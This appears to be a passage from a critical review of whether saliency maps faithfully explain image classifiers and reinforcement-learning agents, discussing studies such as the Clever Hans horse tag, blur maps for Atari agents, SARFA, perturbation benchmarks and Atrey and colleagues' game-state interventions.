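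Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In a simple test, they found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 or higher on all three of the other 2022 study's main measures. They propose training a classifier to tell from a single map whether it came from a network with a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts in pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 not to, then tested the classifier on maps from networks it had not seen. It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise added to the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing and 51% when the maps were pure noise.

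The classifier even did well on images without the shortcut if they belonged to the class associated with it (84 to 90%). So the maps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of the shortcut it had to detect. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for has no such examples, so the result doesn't contradict the main finding about unknown shortcuts.

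### Shortcuts that maps have found

Saliency maps have nevertheless uncovered real shortcuts. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed LRP maps for a horse classifier of an older type that is not a deep network. For some photographs, the maps highlighted a source tag in a corner instead of the horse. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

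The horse tag was an easy shortcut for a map to reveal. It was visible, it occupied one small area, and anyone who saw it highlighted would realise that it had nothing to do with horses. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. The scanner may affect the whole image slightly, which would leave no particular area for a map to highlight.

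The test with the car provided most of the evidence for the shortcut. Maps also highlight tags that networks ignore, so the highlighted text only gave Lapuschkin and colleagues a good reason to suspect a shortcut, which they confirmed by changing the picture. Once someone suspects a particular feature, they can compare predictions with and without it and no longer need the map. Maps are useful for suggesting what to test, and false alarms are tolerable if testing takes little effort. Missed shortcuts are a bigger problem, because nobody will test for a feature they never suspected. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers first train a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

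### What people can tell from the maps

A correct map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one type of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

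Most participants noticed that the second network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but opinions varied widely and some still recommended it. They were much more decisive about networks with other defects, such as a randomised last layer, where they relied mostly on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong. A shortcut is harder to detect from predictions because they can all look right.

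The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned one group about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings for the network that relied on one:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but a rating of 3 is neutral. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the network. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses in advance, so its result is explicitly about the tag and the reader has less to infer. The fourth premise is that a reader can get from a highlighted region to the right concept, and that step seems to be an obstacle in practice.

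Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether people can predict a network's performance from its maps. They assigned each of 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how often ResNet-50 labelled that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more images the network would label correctly. Kares and colleagues also computed seven mathematical measures of the maps, two of which are in the last rows of the table.

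| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM helped people most, although its lead over guided backpropagation on single images was not statistically significant. On that task, all three groups did only slightly better than chance. They still rated their satisfaction with the explanations at about 3.9 out of 5 on average, and neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between methods. How much people like a map is therefore a poor guide to whether they understand the network.

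It's unclear whether the maps helped at all, because no group worked without them, and a person can often tell from a photograph alone that it will be hard to classify. The presentation also differed between groups. Grad-CAM's colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the guided backpropagation map was shown on its own below a copy of the photograph.

Other studies had similarly mixed results. Kares and colleagues report that Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers in a study by Colin and colleagues, and let people predict better than chance in a study by Kim and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

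Kares and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did best on four of their seven measures, and they tentatively suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness to the network matters most. This seems like poor advice despite the method's good deletion score. Its maps hardly change with the class being explained, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from them about why the network chose one class over another.

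### Agreement with human annotation

The share of a map that falls inside the object's box measures localisation, which is how well the map matches the region a person would mark. Localisation is easy to confuse with faithfulness. If a network recognises horses by a source tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and scores near zero on localisation, while a map that traces the horse scores high but hides the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that agreement with human judgement supports a map's plausibility but not its faithfulness.

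The distinction matters in medicine, where doctors can mark the correct region. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists at outlining signs of disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on signs that were small or had complex shapes.

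That is a good reason not to use the maps to show doctors where a disease is. It doesn't show whether the maps misrepresent the network, because the network may not use the same parts of the image as a radiologist. For example, it might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A map that highlighted the tube would then be faithful to the network but would count as a localisation error.

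Localisation can indicate how well the network is doing. Kares and colleagues found that people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes where more of the map fell inside the object's bounding box, at least with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident.

But an unfaithful map can also get a high localisation score. In the pictures that Taimeskhanov and colleagues made, a person asked to mark the objects would outline both. A map that highlighted both would match those outlines perfectly, although the network could use only one of the objects.

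## Saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents and tests of their fidelity

Unlike a classifier, which labels each picture separately, a reinforcement learning agent makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it receives a state (in Atari video games, usually the screen), chooses an action and receives a reward, such as points in the game. Training adjusts the agent's network so that it earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less.

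*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents and notes that most of the experiments used Atari games. Only 55 of the 238 papers in the survey that deal directly with explaining agents compare their explanations with those of another method, so there is much less evidence about which maps to trust for agents than for classifiers.

### Policies, values and advantages

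A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose moving left has an expected return of 12, moving right has an expected return of 8, and the policy picks each half the time. Then V is 10, and the advantages are 2 for left and −2 for right.

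A deep Q-network (DQN) has one output for each action, its estimate of Q, and normally picks the action with the largest. An actor-critic network outputs both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of V (the critic). Anyone who makes a saliency map for an agent therefore has to decide which of these quantities to explain, and the answer affects the map. For a Q-value,

∂Q/∂xᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ + ∂A/∂xᵢ

and the first term is the same for every action. If a high score on the screen raises the estimates for left and right equally, the score display will be bright in both maps, although it has no bearing on which way the agent moves. Srinivas and Fleuret raised a similar problem for classifiers, where adding one function to every logit changes the gradient maps but not the probabilities. In a classifier that function could be anything. In a Q-network it has a meaning, since it estimates how well the game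 is going, and a user may want to know where that estimate comes from. Someone who only wants to explain the choice can subtract one action's Q-value from another's, which removes V.

A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so agents either receive several recent frames at once or carry information forward in a recurrent memory. A saliency map of the current frame leaves out whatever that memory supplies. Rewards can also come long after the action that earned them, and then the reason for the action may not be on the screen.

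Finally, an agent's decisions affect what it sees next. If altering a feature changes the action only 1% of the time, a saliency map of a single decision will barely show that feature. Over 100 independent decisions, however, the chance of at least one different action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and that action may change the rest of the game.

### What carries over from classifiers

Researchers who study agents often call the gradient map a Jacobian map. A network's Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and each row is the gradient map of one output. Results that follow from the mathematics of derivatives therefore apply to agents without further experiments. For example, a gradient map of V will highlight an input that only cancels noise in another, and gradient times input will change if a program stores black as −1 instead of 0. The impossibility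 theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to integrated gradients on a Q-network as well as on a classifier, if the network is flexible enough.

Finding out how large these errors are in a trained agent requires experiments as well as mathematics. Error rates measured on ImageNet photographs may not apply to Atari agents, because Atari screens have flat backgrounds and a few small objects, and the networks that play on them often have only a few layers. Perturbation maps need new tests too, because they depend on how the network responds to a particular alteration of a particular kind of picture.

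### Blurring the screen

Jacobian maps were the main visual tool for deep agents until 2018, but their quality was generally poor. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the fact that changing an image in the direction of the gradient usually produces something that doesn't look like a screen from the game. The pixels that would change the output most therefore need not form a recognisable object.

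Their alternative blurs one small area at a time. Let I be the current frame, B a blurred copy of it, and M a soft round spot, close to 1 at its centre and fading to 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The score of the area for the policy is

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π stands for the actor's logits, since Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. For the critic, the score is half the squared change in V. They blur only the latest frame and leave the earlier ones as they were. The frames are 80 by 80 pixels, and centring the spot on every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 runs of the network per frame.

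Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, which is closer to a meaningful change than a pattern of altered pixels. But blurring doesn't change a plain area, so if an agent fires because the space above its ship is empty, that space gets a score of zero. Squaring the difference also removes its sign, so the map doesn't show whether an object counted for or against the chosen action.

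The formula has a less obvious weakness because it uses logits. Suppose three actions have logits (2, 1, 0). If blurring one area raises all three by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but S is ½ × 3 = 1.5. Blurring another area might change the logits to (1, 2, 0). The most probable action then changes, but S is only 1, lower than for the area that had no influence on the policy.

### What the maps seemed to reveal

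Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents with a recurrent memory on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and watched videos of the agents' saliency maps. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From the play alone, they had thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, almost nothing in the maps was bright except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

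In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and then the critic's map did too, which they interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces behind it. The critic's map suddenly lit up at the site of the tunnel and stayed bright for the next 70 frames, so they inferred that the agent switches in and out of a "tunneling mode".

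An agent that depended completely on the ball could still produce the Pong map, in which the ball is dark. The blur affects only the latest frame, and the agent's memory holds information from earlier frames, which the network may be able to use to work out where the ball is now. The map does support the narrower claim that the latest frame adds little information about the ball. Showing that the agent had overfitted to its opponent would require testing it against a different one. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) tests such interpretations by changing the game, and concludes that the maps are best treated as an exploratory tool.

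Greydanus and colleagues also tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the memory's values by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy may simply be most sensitive to disturbances of any kind at that moment.

The maps were perhaps most useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that several partly trained agents were following the corridors and ignoring the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the rewards, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The missing penalty is a likely explanation for the agents' behavior, and it doesn't depend on the maps being right.

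### The hint-pixel experiment

For a more controlled test, Greydanus and colleagues gave one group of agents a shortcut. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one of which lit up to show the action a strong "expert" agent considered best, and trained the group to predict the expert's choices from these frames. A control group had the same task, but its hint pixels were random. After training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play.

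The blur maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that had useful hints. The control agents saw hint pixels too, so the difference isn't just due to the pixels being conspicuous. Adebayo and colleagues later got a worse result with hospital tags on X-rays, which several maps highlighted whether or not the network used them.

It was also an easy case. The hints are well away from the game and in the current frame, so memory plays no part. More importantly, these agents learned by imitating an expert, which makes them classifiers with actions as labels. The saliency maps' success on them is weak evidence that the maps work for agents that learned from delayed rewards.

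Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The correct answer was the control agent.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who identified the more robust agent rose from 11 to 18 of 31. When asked what the other agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement, though the students' comments about "the green dots" suggest that the maps account for most of it. Thirteen students still failed to identify the more robust agent, even though the maps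 highlighted an obvious shortcut.

### Explaining one action

The blur formula sums the changes over all actions, so it gives the same map whichever action the user asks about. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticize this and an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues. That method scores an object by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when the object disappears.

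A chess position in which the best move is a bishop move that traps two black pieces illustrates both problems. White's queen plays no part in this move, but removing the queen makes every move worse, so both methods highlight it. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the best move, and the blur formula highlights that pawn too.

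Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the Q-values into proportions with a softmax. Let P be the proportion for the chosen action â, and let s′ be the state after the alteration:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If all the Q-values fall by the same amount, Δp is zero, which takes care of the queen. Then SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies the softmax to the others, and measures how much their proportions have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. It converts D to a number between 0 and 1, and combines that number with Δp by taking their harmonic mean:

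K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. For example, suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0), so it picks the first. The table shows the result of each formula for three alterations, with the Q-values treated as logits in the blur formula.

| Effect of the alteration | Blur formula | Fall in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
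| All three Q-values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action's falls by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Only the third action's rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

SARFA handles the first two rows well, but the third is harder to judge. Puri and colleagues want a low score there because the alteration doesn't affect the value of the chosen action. But it raises the third action's value to match the first's, and a slightly larger rise would change the agent's decision. The agent's choice therefore uses that feature, by the definition of use adopted here. A chess player might well say that the pawn explains why White didn't play the other bishop move.

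SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 gives Q-values of (20, 10, 0) but doesn't change the agent's choices. When the Q-values after each alteration are also multiplied by 10, the scores in the last two rows, which differed only slightly before, become 0.67 and 0.15.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players of intermediate strength 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the solution:

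| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blur formula | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Fall in the chosen Q-value | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped, and the other two did harm. (The paper describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which doesn't fit its own figures.) These results measure how well a map points a person to a good move. A map that marked the pieces a grandmaster would mention could do just as well while misrepresenting the program. The same limitation applies to the paper's other main test, in which SARFA's scores agreed better than the others' with the pieces that three experts had marked in 100 puzzles. Both experiments used Stockfish 10, which searches through possible moves with a heuristic measure of each position and did not learn by reinforcement.

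Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limits of SARFA. It only removes pieces, so it can't show that an empty square matters. Some removals produce impossible positions, and removing one piece at a time misses pieces that work together.

### A benchmark on four games

Earlier researchers had judged agents' saliency maps mostly by eye or by asking people. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran what they believe was the first computational comparison of the maps' fidelity. They trained a DQN on each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and tested occlusion, RISE, LIME, the blur map and SARFA on 1,000 states per game.

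Huber and colleagues began with the randomisation test, replacing the weights layer by layer from the output down. Most of the maps changed substantially. The blur map changed little when only the output layer was random, although that layer has the most direct effect on which action the agent picks. To find out why, they altered the method in two ways. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action's output, as occlusion does, made the map depend far more on the output layer.

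A short calculation suggests the reason. Let d be the change that an alteration causes in the last hidden layer, and W the weights of the output layer, with one row for each of n actions. The blur formula gives ½‖Wd‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance c², the average of this is

½ n c² ‖d‖²

With a random output layer, the map on average shows how strongly each area disturbs the hidden layer, multiplied by a constant that rescaling the map removes. A trained output layer will give a similar map if its rows point in many different directions. The weights matter much more for a single action, because its score depends on w·d, which can be positive, negative or zero for the same disturbance d, depending on the weights w. Huber and colleagues present their result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism of counting every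 action.

Next they ran an insertion test. They covered the whole screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in the order of the map's scores, and recorded the Q-value (divided by its value for the full screen) and the advantage of the action the agent had originally chosen. They did this with a black cover and with a cover of random pixels. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps. The table shows the average areas under the curve for Frostbite; higher is better.

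| Measure and cover | Occlusion | Blur map | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| Advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Advantage, random pixels | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

No method did well on all four measures across the four games, although one version of LIME came first or second on all four measures in Breakout. With random pixels as the cover, the random map scored highest for the advantage in both Frostbite and Space Invaders, but its lead was tiny. In Frostbite it beat the blur map by 0.02. The scores there had a standard deviation of about 1.2 across states, so each average was uncertain by roughly 0.04 even if the 1,000 states were independent. It is safer to say that the best methods were indistinguishable from the random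 map on that measure.

Much of the pattern comes from what replaces the covered pixels. Occlusion and SARFA used black in these runs, and they did well when the test also used black. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey, its Q-value score rose from 0.56 to 3.54 in the test with random pixels and fell from 5.65 to 0.50 in the test with black. They had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked in both tests, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result. A map made with one kind of alteration seems to predict how the agent responds to that kind, but not much about how it responds to others.

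The high scores are also odd because they suggest that the agent valued partly blacked-out screens several times as highly as the real one. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, when the whole screen is visible. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, an area of 5.65 means that the curve averaged 5.65. A faithful map should quickly restore the estimate to its original level without going far beyond it. Overshooting raises the score, but it may have more to do with strange inputs than with what the agent uses in play.

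The difference between value and advantage is easier to interpret. With black covers, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, while occlusion did much better than SARFA on the Q-value. In Breakout, the fourth game, versions of LIME led on both measures. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the on-screen score, while all the other methods regularly did. This would make sense if the score affects the agent's estimate of its prospects but not its choice of move.

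The SARFA results are in some doubt because the benchmark's appendix gives K as the divergence D, where Puri and colleagues have 1 / (1 + D). This would reverse the intended effect, since an alteration that lowered only the chosen action's Q-value would have D = 0 and score zero. The formula may be a mistake in the text that isn't in the code, but anyone who relies on these results should check the code.

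### Learning to draw the map

VisionMask, from 2025, replaces fixed rules with a second network that learns to produce the maps. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues train this network on recorded play while keeping the agent's weights fixed. For each possible action, the network outputs a mask with values between 0 and 1, and the program replaces the masked-out parts of the screen with the game's background. Training aims for the agent to still choose its original action when that action's mask is applied, but not when another action's mask is applied. When the chosen action's mask is inverted, leaving only the supposedly irrelevant parts, the agent should have no preference among actions. A penalty on the mask's area stops the network from keeping the entire screen.

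Zuo and colleagues measured how often the agent picked the same action from the masked screen, and also ran insertion tests. Two of their six environments show how much the results vary:

| Method | Super Mario: same action | Super Mario: insertion | Highway driving: same action | Highway driving: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur map | 16.9% | 20.2 | 92.7% | 24.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 21.4 | 97.6% | 25.6 |
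| RISE | 80.5% | 38.0 | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 67.6 | 98.1% | 25.8 |

The first measure favors VisionMask, which was trained to do nearly the same thing, keep the action unchanged. It also disadvantages the blur map and SARFA, whose scores were never meant to be used as masks. If most of a map's scores are low, using it as a mask removes most of the screen, even if the order of the scores is perfect. Insertion depends only on the order, so VisionMask's large lead on insertion in Super Mario is more convincing, though it hardly leads in the driving game.

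The choice of fill-in affects the scores, as it did in Huber and colleagues' benchmark. In Super Mario, VisionMask had a better insertion score with the background as fill-in (67.5) than with black (51.7), but a better deletion score with black (16.8 against 20.4, where lower is better). A network that learns by trial and error which masks produce a given action could discover masks that work for the wrong reasons, for example by cutting the outline of an object into the picture. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent, but Kares and colleagues found with classifiers that people's satisfaction with maps is a poor indicator of their understanding.

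### Following the maps through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked how each object's share of the saliency changes during training, instead of interpreting single maps. They added up the scores of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of 50 screens. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network's weights and can't be explained by edges that a map would highlight for any network.

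In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms began in much the same way, with the ball and paddle gaining saliency at the expense of the bricks and score. The bricks' share later rose to about 60% for the two algorithms that learn Q-values, but stayed around 20% for the two actor-critic ones. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-value agents lost nearly all their points, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall, which had small shares for all the agents, had no measurable effect on any of them.

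This is some of the best evidence that saliency maps can track what an agent uses, because a difference between the maps matched a difference in behaviour that arose independently of them. But the match involves only two groups of algorithms, which also differ in other ways. Beylier and colleagues say that the shares alone can't establish what a policy uses.

Their Pong experiment is weaker evidence. Agents earned rewards from one ball or from two, and when they could reach only one, they usually went for the ball with the larger share of the saliency. But the rewards could have produced both the map and the preference. More interestingly, a second ball that earned no reward in training still had a noticeable share of the saliency, and agents still sometimes went after it.

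Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, and for the Atari games they use the version that passes on only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues proved that maps of this kind tend to become independent of the later layers as networks get deeper. This flaw is unlikely to be responsible for the main results, because they held up when Beylier and colleagues repeated them with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method.

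### Training on saliency maps

Some researchers now use saliency maps to train networks. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded behaviour without rewards and receive a task only later. Such agents do well when their input is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, but much worse when it is video. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, the part of the network that summarises the image, because it tends to respond to irrelevant regions.

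Their remedy computes the gradient of Q with respect to the pixels, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and blanks out the rest. The encoder's output must then be usable, for both the full image and the masked one, to predict the next state given the action and to predict which action led from one state to the next.

This assumes that large gradients mark the pixels that matter to how the scene moves, which there are reasons to doubt. Q depends on the same encoder that Sun and colleagues consider faulty, so early in training the mask may well preserve the irrelevant regions they want to remove. And when Shah and colleagues retrained classifiers on parts of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 16 control tasks, which is a good reason to use the technique but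 weak evidence that the masks are faithful, since predicting from incomplete images could help an encoder whatever the masks show. A comparison with random masks of the same size would separate the two explanations.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, make the map part of the reward itself. They train models that answer questions about images after writing out their reasoning, and each training image has a box drawn around the region needed for the answer. Besides rewards for a correct answer and the right format, the model earns

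(saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole image)

Gong and colleagues need a map that can be computed quickly enough to use on every answer. Theirs counts only what each image patch contributes directly to the output through the attention layers, leaving out anything that passes through other words or patches first. They acknowledge that it "may not be the most faithful" option, but it did about as well as methods that need more computation in deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

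A map that is faithful before training can become unfaithful once training rewards the model for changing it. Suppose the patches inside the box contribute 30 units directly and the rest of the image 70, for a reward of 0.3. If training shifts 60 of those 70 units to indirect routes, the reward rises to 30/40, or 0.75, but the answer still depends on the rest of the image as much as before. Gong and colleagues report that their training improves the models' accuracy and the faithfulness of their reasoning. To rule out rerouting, one would alter the image outside the box before and after training and check whether the answers have become less sensitive to those changes.

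The reward also assumes that a model should use the region a person would mark. That may be a sensible goal, but the reward makes agreement with human annotation a training target, so a high score no longer helps show whether the model relies on something else.

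## Testing explanations of agents by changing the game

People who explain an agent with a saliency map usually talk about things in the game, such as tunnels, enemies and scores, but the map only assigns importance values to pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that testing a claim about a tunnel requires changing the tunnel. They began by surveying how other researchers had used the maps.

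### What researchers had concluded from the maps

In a set of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty of the claims also proposed an explanation of what the agent did. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims, including those about the overfitted Pong agent and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout. They supported none of the eight with an experiment.

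Some claims would be hard to test. One paper reports that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest shot at a diver it had "misunderstood as an enemy". It is unclear what observation could show that a network had not misunderstood something. Another paper claims that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when the bright area of the saliency map moves from the other cars to the countdown.

The three supported claims are more useful. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down and found that their agent still shot from the left. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen supply. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

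To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The form forces the author to name a behaviour that someone could look for.

### Changing pixels and changing the game state

An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the positions of objects, the remaining bricks and the score. The game program draws the screen from that state, the network turns the screen into an action, and the action changes the state. Saliency methods work on the screen after it has been drawn. Blurring the ball leaves its position in memory unchanged and produces an image the game would never draw. If a researcher changes the state instead, the program draws the new screen.

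Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirror image of the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention disturbs more than the one thing it was meant to change. Most saliency methods produce distortions. The most informative change for testing a claim about tunnels is one that alters the game state but still leaves a tunnel.

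They made such changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set every variable. They trained one actor-critic agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state, they computed a Jacobian map, a blur map and an object map. They made the object map with Iyer and colleagues' method of removing objects.

### The tunnel in Breakout

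In the recommended form, the Breakout claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball towards it. If that is right, the tunnel should stay about as bright on the saliency map when it moves sideways with the rest of the wall.

The tunnel faded on the saliency map when the bricks moved left and became brighter when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, Atrey and colleagues also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They concluded that the brightness depends heavily on location, and that the tunnel's appearance had only coincided with the brightness.

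This experiment is harder to interpret than it looks, because a map can change in this way and still be faithful. Let r be 1 if there is a gap on the right of the wall and 0 otherwise, let l be the same for the left, and suppose the critic's estimate is

V = 2r + 0l

Closing a gap on the right lowers V by 2, while closing one on the left doesn't change it. A perfect saliency map would therefore highlight only the gap on the right. The agent has learned that a hole in one place is valuable, but not that tunnels are valuable in general. The convolutional layers of a typical Atari network apply the same filters everywhere, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position, so the network need not treat the two gaps alike. If the agent dug most of its tunnels on one side during training, it had few chances to learn about tunnels on the other.

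The result undermines the claim that the agent responds to tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the saliency map is unfaithful. The map may be faithful to an agent that doesn't respond to tunnels in general, or it may be unfaithful, in which case it was never good evidence for the claim. The experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

One could also test the saliency map by closing the tunnel in each position and comparing the change in the network's output with the map's score. Counting how often the agent sends the ball through a tunnel that has moved would test whether it aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues report the maps for this case but not where the ball went, so their agent might still aim at tunnels.

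### The score display in Amidar

In the saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might be using the score to track its position on its usual route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. To test this, they changed only the displayed score, in four ways, and ran each version for 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples.

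All four changes altered the total reward over time, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time much as it did in the normal game. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
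| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text calls the object-map correlations insignificant for all but one of the changes, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy hardly matters, because with about 1,000 time steps even a weak correlation is significant on the usual test, and neighbouring time steps are not independent anyway. The largest correlation in the table explains about 8% of the variation, and some of that could be an artefact, since the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after a death.

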